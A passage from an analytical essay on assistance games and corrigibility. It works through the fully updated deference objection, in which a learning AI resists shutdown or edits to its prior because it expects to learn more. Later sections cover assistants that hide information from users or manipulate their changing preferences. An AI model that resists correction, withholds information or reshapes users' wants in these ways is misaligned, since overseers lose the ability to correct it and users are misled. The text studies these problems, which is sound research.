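An optimal R defers only if it is uncertain about the value of its action, H is reliable enough relative to that uncertainty, asking takes little enough time and effort, and H isn't missing information that R has. When one of these conditions fails, deferring can be suboptimal, and sometimes R is right not to defer. Few people would call the preschool car misaligned for having no switch within the toddler's reach, or object to a robot that picks up a mug without permission. A definition that required R to defer in every case would exclude these assistants.

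But a robot with a bad prior reasons the same way. Suppose again that H errs 10% of the time. A robot that puts the probability of the bad case at 1% ignores the switch. This benefits H if the estimate is correct, but if the true figure is 10%, H loses 2.7 on average. The robot meets the own-belief standard either way, but it meets the actual-human standard only if its estimate is correct, and it cannot tell from its own beliefs whether it is. Even a refusal from H doesn't help much, because the robot has already concluded that refusals are usually mistakes. Carey's sign-error game is an extreme case of this problem.

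Carey argues that designers should expect the first version of an advanced system to contain errors, so the system should accept redirection despite those errors. According to *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of his work, it would be better if obeying a shutdown command depended only on one small, verified module being correct, rather than on the robot's whole prior and model of rewards.

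*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes one way to design an agent that lets itself be switched off. The agent has five separate objectives instead of one. Deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness and limiting side effects all take priority over the fifth, doing the task, however well the agent expects to do it. The paper proves that such an agent is corrigible in a single round of Garber and colleagues' game. It also bounds the probability of a safety violation over many rounds when the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly.

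Carey and Everitt propose instead that R should maximize reward subject to the constraints of shutdown instructability. They acknowledge that this is hard to apply directly, because whether H is vigilant and whether R can be turned off without loss both depend on H's true reward function. Designers who knew that function could just tell R to maximize it.

Requiring R to defer lowers the average reward whenever optimal play would have R act alone. In the file deletion game, the average falls from 7/4 to 1 if R always waits. Whether this is a real loss depends on what the reward function includes. Garber and colleagues note that the shared reward may not capture everything H wants, and the reward in their game gives no weight to being asked. If H valued being asked about legacy code at more than 1.5 each time, always waiting would be the optimal policy.

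## The fully updated deference objection

In the off-switch game, an uncertain robot R defers to H because H knows something that R does not. But R could learn what H knows and then act without H. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, bases an objection on this possibility. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute, describes the article as a reply from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, to CHAI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Ivan Vendrov found that this objection was the most common reason the alignment researchers he knew gave for rejecting the approach.

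A robot R is fully updated when it expects that no further evidence about θ would be worth gathering. The objection is that R will resist being switched off long before it reaches that point, because it can predict that it will get there.

### Why learning first beats shutting down

Suppose R looks after a family's plot of land and assigns equal probability to the family wanting flowers, vegetables or a lawn. Call the corresponding reward functions U₁, U₂ and U₃. Arbital's argument goes as follows.

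1. R does not know which of the three functions is the true one, and no single garden is nearly best by all three.
2. R believes that what the family do depends on what they want, and that they would do fairly well by themselves.
3. R starts planting flowers, and the family go to switch it off. R concludes that they don't want flowers. Shutting down is now better than acting on its mixture of U₂ and U₃.
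4. Staying on, finding out which of U₂ and U₃ is true and then pursuing it is better still.
5. R can work this out before it has learned anything more, so it resists the shutdown now.

Let 1 be the value of the best garden R could make if it knew what the family wanted, and 0 the value of a useless one. R's estimates might be:

| R's option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Keep planting flowers | 0 |
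| Plant half vegetables and half lawn | 0.5 |
| Shut down and leave the garden to the family | 0.7 |
| Stay on, learn what they want, then make it | 0.95 |

The case for deference depends on the family's garden being worth more (0.7) than a compromise (0.5). R may think it is a much better gardener than the family and still prefer to let them take over, because their garden will at least be the right kind. The case gets stronger as the number of possibilities grows. With ten possibilities left instead of two, a compromise is worth only 0.1, while the family's garden is still worth 0.7. The case fails if people would achieve very little by themselves. Arbital's example is an AI that thinks people want either paperclips or staples. Filling half the universe with each would probably score better than anything people would do unaided.

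Step 4 removes the family's advantage. R loses 0.05 to the time and trouble of learning, and would prefer to shut down only if it lost more than 0.3. Even if learning sometimes led R to make the wrong garden, R would prefer to stay on as long as it expected to make the right one more than 75% of the time. Adding possibilities doesn't help much here, since R expects to find the true one among them.

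R can't predict whether it will settle on vegetables or a lawn, because a Bayesian's present belief is already the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later. But it can predict that it will know more, and that it will never use this knowledge if the family switch it off. Arbital concludes that a sufficiently intelligent but uncertain AI will treat its off switch as it would if it already had the goal it expects to end up with. Arbital suggests that seeing this far ahead would take no more than a very capable person's level of reasoning, and perhaps less.

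Deference also fades in the off-switch game as R learns. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, consider a noisily rational H and an R whose belief about the value of its action is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They prove that R is willing to wait for H exactly when

|μ| ≤ β × σ² / 2

(Their formula divides by β, as *The Off-Switch Game* does.) Suppose R expects its action to be worth 5, and β is 0.05. When σ is 15, the limit is about 5.6, so R waits. Once learning has reduced σ to 10, the limit is 2.5, and R acts without asking. Halving R's uncertainty reduces the limit to a quarter of its value. Arbital's fifth step makes the problem worse, because R has a reason to protect itself while σ is still large.

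### When the truth is not on the list

If the family do want vegetables or a lawn, R's resistance is good for them, because they get a garden worth 0.95 instead of 0.7. But suppose the plot has an old orchard that they want to keep. All three of R's hypotheses involve clearing the trees.

| R's option | R's estimate | True value if they want vegetables or a lawn | True value if they want the orchard |
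|---|---|---|---|
| Half vegetables, half lawn | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shut down | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Learn, then act | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

R calculates its estimates from its own hypotheses, so they are the same in both cases. It may ask whether the family would prefer vegetables or a lawn, get the truthful answer "a lawn", and cut down the orchard. If they shout at it to leave the trees alone, it will treat the shouting as a mistake, because it gives zero probability to their wanting trees. The blog post gives a more extreme example, in which an AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It asks for the colour, learns that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

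With these numbers, the family should let R stay on only if they are at least 74% sure that its list includes what they want, since 0.95 × 0.74 is about 0.7. They would need to be even more sure if the wrong garden could be worse than useless. R can't do this calculation for them, because it is certain that its list is complete.

Arbital uses T for the reward function R would have after taking in all the evidence it could reasonably get, and V for what people really value. The argument would still work even if R's list were very long, provided the best outcome according to T were far from what people would choose according to V. According to Arbital, such a gap is likely for any prior that anyone currently knows how to write down.

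### Uncertainty that R cannot resolve

A designer might try to block step 4 by making R believe that it can never find out which function is true. R would then expect to gain nothing by staying on to learn.

But this also removes R's reason to defer. R valued shutdown at 0.7 because a family will plant vegetables if it wants vegetables and sow grass if it wants a lawn. If families act on their preferences in this way, R can learn what they want by watching them.

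Suppose instead that the family would plant clover in either case. R would then learn nothing by watching them. If clover is worth 0.7 to a family of either kind, R can also plant it, probably better than they can, so it has no reason to leave the job to them.

Finally, what the family want may have no connection with anything they do. R then has no reason to expect a good garden from them. Once it gives up on learning more, it acts on the average of the remaining functions, as the kitchen robot did when it had no way to learn. From then on it behaves like a robot with a fixed goal.

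### Editing the prior

The programmers might notice that R's list is incomplete and try to add "keep the orchard" to it. R has the same reason to resist this as it had to resist the switch. It can predict that the edited robot would conclude from the evidence that the family wanted the orchard, and would leave the trees standing. Under R's current beliefs, that outcome is worth 0, while keeping its old prior is worth 0.95.

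One could give R a wider prior that includes some probability that the first list is wrong. This would have been enough in the sign-error game, because the designer would have thought of the right kind of error. But R will still arrive at some final reward function under the wider prior, and will protect that one too. One reader, commenting on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, says CIRL provides "object-level corrigibility", since people can correct R's beliefs about its objective. The reader wants people to be able to correct R at every level, including how it forms those beliefs, and suspects that Bayesian reasoning itself may be the obstacle.

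According to Arbital, R would instead have to believe that its reasoning about people's wishes will come out wrong however much evidence it collects, and that people reaching for the switch is a sign of this. Such a belief is hard to write down because R, if it sees evidence of a flaw in its conclusions, will normally correct them and trust the result.

Arbital compares the belief R would need with a puzzle from decision theory called Death in Damascus. You must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that you will die in whichever city you end up choosing. If a robot expected whatever it concluded to be wrong, it would still have one good option, which is to shut down. Arbital offers the comparison as a direction for research and leaves open whether any decision theory would make it work.

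### Russell's replies

Russell and Yudkowsky argued about the objection in 2022, and the blog post prints their exchange. One claim in the post was that inferring people's preferences only replaces the original problem with that of writing the rules of inference, which somebody still has to get right the first time. Russell thought this missed the point. He argued that if someone asks you to guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, you make real progress by writing down a square-root algorithm and proving it correct.

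Yudkowsky largely agreed. He thinks a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he added that nobody knows such a rule, and that having one wouldn't make R accept shutdown. If the rule were perfect, R would be what he calls an aligned sovereign, which does the right thing without needing correction, but if it were faulty, R would pursue the wrong thing and still refuse to stop.

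Russell also answered step 4 directly, arguing that the off-switch theorem covers "do nothing and keep observing" like any other action. He sees no problem with R observing if that is guaranteed to be harmless. If R thinks observing might do harm, for example by blocking the train tracks or using scarce resources, he says R should let H decide.

His argument holds in the garden example as long as R's prior includes the harm. Staying on is worth 0.25 more than shutting down in that example. Suppose R thinks there is a 10% chance that staying on would instead leave the family worse off by 1. On average, staying on without permission then gains 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.125, while asking a perfectly reliable family gains 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. So R asks, and shuts down if the family refuses.

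The orchard robot, however, gives no probability to such harm. Staying on looks 0.25 better in every garden on its list, so it gains nothing from asking. If it thinks the family give the wrong answer even 1% of the time, it expects obeying them to be worth slightly less than ignoring them. It might still listen, but as Neth points out, a robot that listens can then overrule what it hears. The theorem applies to "keep observing", as Russell says, but this protects the family only if R's prior gives some probability to their being right to object.

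Russell's answer is that the prior should exclude nothing. He described the AI in the MIRI example as completely certain of a very bad reward function, which he thought could happen only if the designers had given zero probability to everything except universes full of paperclips.

Yudkowsky replied that R doesn't need to be certain to stop exploring. It stops when it expects no more evidence that would resolve its remaining doubts, and then acts on the average of the possibilities it hasn't ruled out. He predicted that for any rule anyone now knows how to state, this average would be so far from human values that maximizing it would destroy everything people care about. He didn't prove this in the exchange, and it would be hard to prove about rules that nobody has written yet.

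Excluding nothing is also hard. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that the robot in an assistance game is uncertain about which utility function a person has, but assumes that they have one. Suppose someone usually picks coffee over tea, tea over cocoa, and cocoa over coffee. No set of values for the three drinks fits this pattern. If all three preferences are equally strong, a robot that assumes the person is noisily rational will find that equal values fit best. It will conclude that the person doesn't care what they drink, although they have a clear preference between any two of the drinks.

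R's model of the human can also exclude the truth, even if its prior over rewards does not. If the model covers every possible way of choosing, any behaviour fits any reward, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. For R to learn anything, the designer must rule out some explanations of behaviour, and might rule out the correct one.

Russell's last reply was that a small error need not matter. Suppose the prior rules out the true function but includes one that differs from it by 0.1%, meaning that a robot maximizing it gives people at least 99.9% of what they could have had. People would probably still do far better than they could alone. In the garden example, they would get 0.999 instead of 0.7.

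This is true, but only because Russell measures the error by its effect on the outcome. A reward function can be nearly right about most things and still lead to a terrible outcome. Suppose R assigns the correct values to 999 of 1,000 plans, the best of which is worth 1. It assigns the last plan a value of 2, when the true value is −10. A robot that maximizes R will choose that last plan. A robot that picks the plan with the highest estimated value tends to pick one it has overestimated, just as a robot whose reward function omits an attribute tends to sacrifice that attribute.

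The blog post concludes that Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether R could end up with a model of what people want that is wrong and cannot be corrected. Everything Russell says makes sense if this could not happen, and everything Yudkowsky says makes sense if it could.

### Misspecification under another name

Vendrov argues that the objection adds nothing to the problem of misspecification. In Arbital's example, the AI gives the family's true reward function zero probability. Any defender of assistance games would agree that this is fatal, so Vendrov instead supposes that R gives the true reward function nonzero probability. R then refuses to shut down because it thinks shutting down would leave people worse off. If R is right, it should refuse, and if it is wrong, a more capable AI should make fewer such mistakes.

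Vendrov saw one serious complication, which is that developers may choose AI systems more for their ability to get things done than for the accuracy of their beliefs, so a powerful system could still be badly wrong about people. He therefore split the objection into two parts: the danger of a wrong prior, and the performance developers give up to keep an AI's beliefs accurate and well calibrated.

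His analysis works for the family that wants vegetables or a lawn. One reader objected that in the orchard case, what counts as a mistake depends partly on the rule R uses to interpret evidence about values. R could know every fact about the orchard and the family's behaviour and still not be mistaken by its own standards. Greater intelligence would help R predict what the family will say about the trees, but its rule still wouldn't treat their words as evidence that the trees matter.

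Vendrov also said that a prior broad enough to include the truth is easy to describe in the abstract, since it could cover every possible computer program. Another reader asked what these programs would take as input, and how R should use a camera image or a memory to tell which program was right. A list of all programs doesn't answer this, so someone still has to supply the human model, which links observations to values.

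Christiano agreed that the objection is closely tied to misspecification, but he didn't think this made it unimportant. He said many researchers expect designers to get the prior wrong, or expect behaviour to leave human values undetermined. They are interested in corrigibility because it might let them survive such errors, so they don't want to assume the errors away. For them, the objection shows that uncertainty about rewards doesn't provide this protection. Vendrov replied that he and Christiano now disagreed mainly about how to teach the subject. He would rather point enthusiasts to the difficulty of inferring goals from behaviour, because that addresses the approach on its own terms.

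### How long R would go on learning

Rohin Shah thinks it is fine for a well-specified assistant to refuse to be switched off. He compares it to parents who care only about their toddler's good, who would not kill themselves because the angry toddler wished them dead. He also isn't worried that such an assistant ends up pursuing a fixed reward function. People distrust fixed reward functions because they expect to specify them wrongly, but an assistant with a lot at stake would take great care to get this one right.

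He gives the example of a superintelligent assistant with billions of years ahead of it. A thousand years is a millionth of a billion years, so it would be worth spending a thousand years to learn a single fact about what people want if there were more than a one-in-a-million chance that the fact would double the value of everything afterwards.

The calculation assumes that R hardly discounts the future. If R valued rewards 0.1% less for each year of delay, a reward delayed by a thousand years would lose 63% of its value. Patience also helps only with questions that R's prior leaves open. The orchard robot could spend a thousand years finding out what kind of grass the family like and still learn nothing about questions its prior had settled. And the more R expects to gain from what it will learn, the more reason it has to avoid being switched off.

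Shah recognizes this limit and says his argument holds "barring misspecification". He worries that a slightly wrong model of humans could lead to a slightly wrong reward function and then to catastrophe. But he doubts that a robot would easily end up approving of murder, given how much evidence there is that people don't want to be murdered. He agreed with another researcher that a robot without a working off switch leaves less room for such errors.

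Christiano thinks the usefulness of uncertainty about rewards depends on how far R is from having learned everything. He thinks it does not remove the basic difficulty of value learning, because somebody still has to write down a procedure that gives the right answer with unlimited data. But R may be far from that limit, and uncertainty might be useful in the meantime. He finds it plausible that uncertainty could serve as a stopgap for a brief period, or for longer if AI systems did much of the work of improving our models of people.

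Arbital's fifth step makes the stopgap less safe, because R can look ahead to the limit. How much this matters depends on R's discount factor. Suppose the garden R would make is worth 0.95 once it is made, and R values it 10% less for each year it must first spend learning. After n years of learning it is worth 0.95 × 0.9ⁿ today, which exceeds 0.7 only if n is below about 2.9. R therefore shuts down when asked if it expects to need five years, while a robot that learns faster and expects to need only one year resists.

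Christiano also suggests that R might learn to be corrigible before it learns everything else. Suppose the family value being able to switch R off, and would lose more than 0.25 if it disobeyed them. Once R has learned this, it will shut down even after it is fully updated, because its deference comes from something it knows about the family, which further learning doesn't change. Christiano thinks fairly modest value learning might be enough for this. If so, fully updated deference wouldn't be a big problem, but uncertainty about rewards would be only a small part of the reason.

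### The debate since 2025

Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, describes MIRI's original conception of corrigibility, in which an AI should understand that it may be flawed and must keep this understanding as it learns more. Gillen compares such an AI to a person who keeps to a moral rule even when their own calculations favour breaking it. It is easy to write a toy prior under which a few chosen beliefs never change, but much harder to build this into a general reasoner that needs to become confident about almost everything else.

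In the discussion below the post, one commenter replied that fully updated deference requires something impossible, namely that a rational agent let people change their minds forever without concluding that they are confused. The commenter also denied that a good Bayesian ever stops being correctable. If a fully updated robot saw evidence that was a billion times less likely under its beliefs (about 30 bits of evidence), it should suspect that it had missed a hypothesis. Physicists accepted relativity despite vast evidence for Newton's mechanics. Similarly, a robot that saw people desperately trying to switch it off should wonder what it had overlooked. Gillen still held that such a robot stops being correctable after some number of updates.

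The commenter's habit is sensible, but it isn't part of Bayes' rule, which only shifts probability among hypotheses already on the list. A robot could have a separate procedure for adding hypotheses when it is surprised, as the open-universe system of Ma and colleagues can add goals during a conversation. But how surprised it is depends on what it already believes. Suppose the orchard robot assigns a 1 in 1,000 probability to the family being thoroughly confused about their own garden. A confused family would protest about the trees every time, so any number of protests adds up to only about 10 bits of surprise. The robot concludes that they are confused and never reaches the 30 bits that would make it look for a better explanation.

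*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, from 2026, is more optimistic about the effect of a protest. It gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and prefers to eat it if nobody objects, but to drop it if somebody does. An AI might likewise prefer to stay on in general but prefer to shut down once someone asks it to. The request should make it think that a rare catastrophe is more likely, especially if people can say how worried they are.

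In the garden example, this would take only a small change in R's beliefs. Suppose a catastrophe would be worth −10 and the request leads R to assign it probability q. Staying on is worth 0.95 × (1 − q) − 10q, which is less than 0.7 once q is above about 2.3%. So R shuts down if it believes even learning more carries a risk this large. If it thinks the danger comes only from acting too early, it can respond to the request by staying on and learning more carefully.

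The paper argues that anyone who expects an AI to resist in such a case must assume that the AI is badly confused about human preferences or hardly cares about them, even when people state them emphatically, and that this assumption needs a separate defence. The orchard robot fits this assumption, since its prior does not include what the family are shouting about. Russell and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether designers would build such a robot by accident.

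### The right target and the near miss

The objection only weakly supports the conclusion that optimal play is the wrong definition of alignment. If R's prior and human model are correct, its refusal to shut down gives the family a garden worth 0.95 instead of 0.7, and they would endorse the refusal if they knew what R knew. If they value keeping control for its own sake, the true reward function includes that, and an optimal R takes it into account. Yudkowsky grants that a perfect learning rule would produce an aligned sovereign. According to Arbital, people with such a rule could tell the AI to improve itself as fast as it liked.

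The orchard robot fails the actual-human standard, as it should, because the true distribution of θ includes families who want to keep their trees. It therefore doesn't count against that standard either. But it passes the own-belief standard while making a garden that is worthless to the family, so the objection, like the sign-error game, is a reason not to use the own-belief standard alone.

The argument gives much better support to the claim that designers who aim at optimal play but miss get little protection from having aimed at it. This matters because designers also use a definition of alignment as a target. Shah calls assistance games "math poetry about what we want", and a good description of what we want can still be a dangerous target if designs that narrowly miss it can't be corrected. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes the related point that the off-switch result applies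 only to an AI that is already trying to maximize a human's utility. Nobody knows how to build such an AI reliably, so the paper looks for a way to make an AI accept updates whatever its goal is. The separate deference objective in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* would also give R a reason to defer after it had learned everything about the task.

Uncertainty does give some protection. While R is learning, it asks questions, accepts correction on any point that its prior leaves open, and stops if it thinks that continuing might be harmful. This protects against the errors that R's designers allowed for. But people most need an off switch for errors that nobody anticipated, and those are the most likely to be missing from the prior.

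## Assistants that influence what people see or want

The orchard robot failed the family because its prior left out what they wanted. But even if R's prior and human model are correct and R plays optimally, it might do things many people would object to, such as keeping information from H or changing what H wants.

### Hiding information for H's benefit

In the original game, both players see the whole state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies a version in which each player sees only part of it. After every step, H and R each receive an observation that depends on the new state and on both players' actions, so R can affect what H sees. An action by R counts as interference if another action would have had the same effects and the same immediate reward but given H a more informative observation.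 One observation is more informative than another if H could produce the second from the first, by blurring it or deleting parts of it, but could not produce the first from the second.

Because R shares H's goals, it often has a reason to reveal information to H. In one example, R installs software on a machine that keeps no log, and the installation works half the time. H then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so H doesn't run it and gets 0. If R turns logging on first, H runs the experiment only after a successful installation, and the average rises to 0.5. An optimal R therefore reveals its own failures, whereas earlier work found that training on human approval can reward a system for hiding error messages. If R sees nothing that H doesn't, there is always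 an optimal pair of policies in which R never interferes with what H observes.

This changes when R has information of its own. Suppose H wants to install one of ten versions of a program. H sees a list of the available versions, but only R knows which of them work with H's other software, and R can only remove versions from the list. A version that works is worth 1 and any other is worth 0. If four versions are available and one works, an H who sees the full list finds the right one a quarter of the time and earns 0.25 on average. If R removes the other three, H installs the only one left and earns 1. In this game, R removes entries in every optimal pair, so the joint standard requires R to hide them.

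This seems to contradict the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by looking at R's whole policy instead of its individual actions. If H knows that R removes exactly the versions that don't work, H learns more from the short list than from the full one. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which R could not have given H more information by switching to another policy with the same effects on the world.

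R may also interfere to find out what H wants. In another example, H chooses between two computers for a job today, and R will later choose one for H on its own. H cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processing, and a little about the make of an ordinary processor. Both of today's computers are ordinary. Getting the preferred make today is worth 1, and getting the preferred kind of computer later is worth 10. If R thinks each preference is equally likely to go either way, the expected rewards are:

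| What R shows H | H's choice today | R's choice later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true specifications | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| One computer disguised as a graphics machine | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |

The disguise makes H reveal the more important preference but leads to a worse choice today. H and R could also earn 10.5 without deception if H saw the true specifications and picked the first computer to mean "I like graphics machines" and the second to mean the opposite. But they would have to agree on this code beforehand, as with the unlabelled buttons, and most people would simply pick the processor they prefer. If H chooses that way, R's best response is the disguise.

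Interference is unnecessary if H and R can tell each other everything they know. Emmons and colleagues doubt that communication removes the need for it in practice, because talking takes time and effort and the two may misunderstand each other. An assistant with many decisions to make can't ask about all of them.

Human error can make interference optimal even when neither player has private information. Suppose H must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. R can show H either a manual with the exact values or a summary that only identifies the better setting. With β = 1, after reading the manual, H picks the better setting 99.9% of the time if it is worth 7, but only 73% of the time if it is worth 1. With the summary, H expects the better setting to be worth 4 and picks it 98% of the time. The manual yields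 3.86 on average and the summary yields 3.93, so R withholds the manual.

This example depends heavily on the noisily rational formula, in which people get careless when they know that little is at stake. The formula implies that someone who has just read which setting is better would still choose the other one 27% of the time, which is implausible. The result also reverses for a less reliable person. At β = 0.5 the manual yields 3.71 and the summary 3.52, because this person avoids more mistakes by knowing when a lot is at stake than they add by knowing when little is.

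Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products, each worth the sum of one quality that H could see and another that only R might see. R could hide products from H, but then H couldn't use what it knew about them. When R had no private information, hiding anything lowered the reward. The more private information R had, the more products it was best to hide. When H chose almost at random, R did best by hiding as many as it could, which amounts to making the choice for H.

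### Whether this is misalignment

There is a good case for calling these robots aligned, because they share H's goals exactly and leave H better off on average by H's own reward function. A shop that lists only the chargers that fit a customer's phone does much the same thing, and customers appreciate it. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because an H who knows R's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, though with less certainty than before.

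However, few people know their assistant's policy. A person who is fooled by the disguised computer has a false belief that R caused. Even someone who knew that R sometimes does this couldn't tell on which days. Hiding things also removes evidence that people could use to catch R's mistakes, and H can't tell a helpful filter from a self-serving one. Emmons and colleagues expect that future assistants may interfere for a mix of good and bad reasons, and suggest telling users when it happens and letting them override it.

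The payoffs in these examples leave out any value H places on being shown the truth. Disguising the specifications gains 4.5, so if H's dislike of the false description outweighs that gain, an optimal R shows the true ones. R would probably still shorten the list of program versions, since few people would mind. Optimal play can therefore distinguish the acceptable cases from the objectionable ones, but only if θ includes how people feel about being misled.

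### People who are still finding out what they like

H knows θ in all of these games. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies the game mentioned earlier, in which H is still learning a fixed θ from experience. R sees only H's requests and does not have to follow them.

If H already knew the best option and asked for it more often than any other, R could serve the most frequent request, and its expected number of mistakes would stay finite however long the game lasted. If H is still learning, the same rule can fail permanently. Suppose coffee pleases H on 50% of mornings and a new kind of tea would please H on 80%, but the first cup of tea is bad. If H always asks for whatever has gone best so far, H never asks for tea again. If R serves the most frequent request, it settles on coffee too, and H misses about 30 pleasant mornings in every 100.

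Chan and colleagues found that the best robots for a learner tend to try out options on H's behalf first, then watch while H chooses, and finally act on what they have seen. This can succeed whenever H most often asks for the option with the best record so far. People who choose well alone aren't always the easiest to help. The H who repeated successes and switched after failures let R infer every result, but would never settle on the best option without R.

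In this game, an optimal R will sometimes serve tea to a person who has asked for coffee. Chan and colleagues count this as help, because the person had θ from the start and only had to discover it. But someone who likes tea after ten cups may have discovered an old taste or acquired a new one, and R would see the same behaviour in both cases.

### Assistants that change what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a model in which θ can change, partly as a result of what R does. In this model, θ stands for a person's whole state of mind, including beliefs, emotions and preferences. A person with one θ can also judge what R does when they have a different θ. People do this when they say that they would hate to be brainwashed, even if they would be happy afterwards.

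In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Some time later she asks it to ignore that and order fast food. Suppose this happens over two evenings. R can refuse the burger, go along with what Alice wants each evening, or spend the first evening soothing her worries about her health over a burger. Her wants might be:

| Alice's wants | Value of a salad | Value of a burger |
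|---|---|---|
| On the first evening | 2 | 0 |
| On the second evening, if R leaves her alone | 1 | 2 |
| On the second evening, if R has talked her round | 0 | 3 |

The best policy depends on which of these wants R serves.

| R's policy | Both evenings judged by her initial wants | Each evening judged by her wants at the time | Both evenings judged by her later wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse (salad, salad) | **4** | 3 | 2 |
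| Go along (salad, burger) | 2 | **4** | 3 |
| Talk her round (burger, burger) | 0 | 3 | **6** |

An R that serves Alice's later wants is rewarded for manipulating her, because it can choose what those wants will be. She really is satisfied at the end, although she would have been horrified on the first evening. An R that serves the wants she has on each evening has no incentive to manipulate her over two evenings, but it does over a longer period. Over n evenings, going along with her original wants earns 2n and changing them earns 3(n − 1), so manipulation earns more when there are at least four evenings. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for people with two possible sets of wants. If R can make the change, and the new wants allow a higher average reward than the old ones, R will make it whenever it plans far enough ahead.

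Serving a person's initial wants can lock in whatever they want when the assistant meets them, even though it looks like the safer choice. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, R can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which he would hate before the first exposure but wants more of afterwards. Serving his initial wants means never showing him any if R meets him before that exposure, but if R meets him later, it means continuing to show him more and reviving his interest if he ever loses it by himself. Serving initial wants can even make people stop wanting what they first wanted. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his ambition encourages him to write for ever, however miserable he becomes.

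Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. One of the most cautious lets R act only in ways that are at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of wants the person could come to have. Suppose that without R, Alice would eat a salad and then a burger. Refusing her the burger is worse by her later wants, and persuading her to change her mind is worse by her initial ones, so R may only go along with her choices. In Bob's case, R may not act at all. They conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

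Existing systems already differ in which wants they serve. According to Carroll and colleagues, a recommender system trained on clicks roughly serves what people want when they click. The usual training of language models on human feedback is closer to serving what people want later, since they judge an answer after reading it and may have been flattered by it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes more broadly that a definition of alignment based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they come to want.

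The assistance game avoids this problem by assuming that θ never changes, so R has no reason to try to change it. If θ does change, the joint, actual-human and own-belief standards don't determine which column of Alice's table to use, because each judges R by a single θ for each person.

### People with no single θ

Some people's preferences don't fit any single θ even at one moment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option and still not find them equally good. If they were equally good, adding a small sum of money to one would settle the choice, but it wouldn't. A reward function can't represent this preference because it assigns each option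 a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

An R that assumes a single θ will misread this person. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* points out that people choosing between incomparable options may choose differently on different occasions, which makes them look irrational. R has less reason to let a person switch it off if that person seems to make mistakes.

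Suppose R asks H to choose between ten pairs of options, and asks again a week later. Four of the pairs are incomparable, and H picks at random in those, so about two of the ten answers change. If R puts the changes down to a fixed error rate ε, it solves

2 × ε × (1 − ε) = 0.2

and concludes that H errs about 11% of the time. In the earlier off-switch example, a robot that put the probability of the bad case at 1% ignored any H who erred more than 3.9% of the time. R would therefore ignore this H, who has not made a single mistake. A noisily rational model leads to a different error. R would conclude that the two countries are worth the same to H, and might pick the one with the cheaper flight.

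The paper's remedy is to let H answer "I can't choose" and to have R learn several utility functions at once. In its example, one option scores 9.1 and 8.9 on H's two utilities, and another scores 9.5 and 3.1. Each is better on one utility, so H keeps both. A third option scores 7.3 and 1.8, and H rejects it in favour of the second, which is better on both. In a simulation, R recovered the two utilities, apart from their scale, from 100 such choices. People who rate the outputs of language models usually can't answer "I can't choose" and must pick one of two outputs.

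Even if R learns both utilities correctly, optimality now rules out fewer behaviors, because staying and moving are both undominated. An R that books the flight without asking and an R that leaves the decision to H can both count as optimal. Most people would want to make this decision themselves, but the two utilities don't represent that preference.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward function for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value against another. They want a general assistant to be aligned with the standards a good assistant should meet, rather than with preferences. The people affected would have to negotiate and agree on those standards.

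### Putting manipulation into the reward

A defender of the assistance game can answer that θ was always meant to cover more than drinks and dinners. It can include wanting to hear the truth, to make one's own decisions and not to be manipulated. If Alice's θ makes a burger she was talked into worth much less than one she chose freely, an optimal R won't talk her into one.

This works formally. Carroll and colleagues prove that for any way of scoring whole histories, including how a person came to want what they want, there is an ordinary decision problem with a fixed reward function and the same optimal policies. The state only has to record the history. But the proof assumes someone has already chosen a scoring rule, and adding Alice's current wants to the state doesn't provide one. R then either serves her wants at the time, with the results in the table, or still has no rule for weighing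 one set of wants against another.

The reply also depends heavily on R's prior. Suppose R scores its policies by Alice's later wants, but knows that for some people being talked round lowers the true reward by 10, whatever they say afterwards. If R gives probability p to Alice being such a person, talking her round has an expected reward of 6 − 10p, while going along with her has a reward of 3. R therefore manipulates her if p is below 30%, and always does so if its prior gives such people zero probability.

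The human model has to be right about manipulated people too. Suppose R starts with p at 40%, and then learns that a salesperson once talked Alice round and that she seemed content afterwards. If R assumes that people who mind such treatment complain nine times in ten, its belief that she minds falls to

0.4 × 0.1 / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 6%

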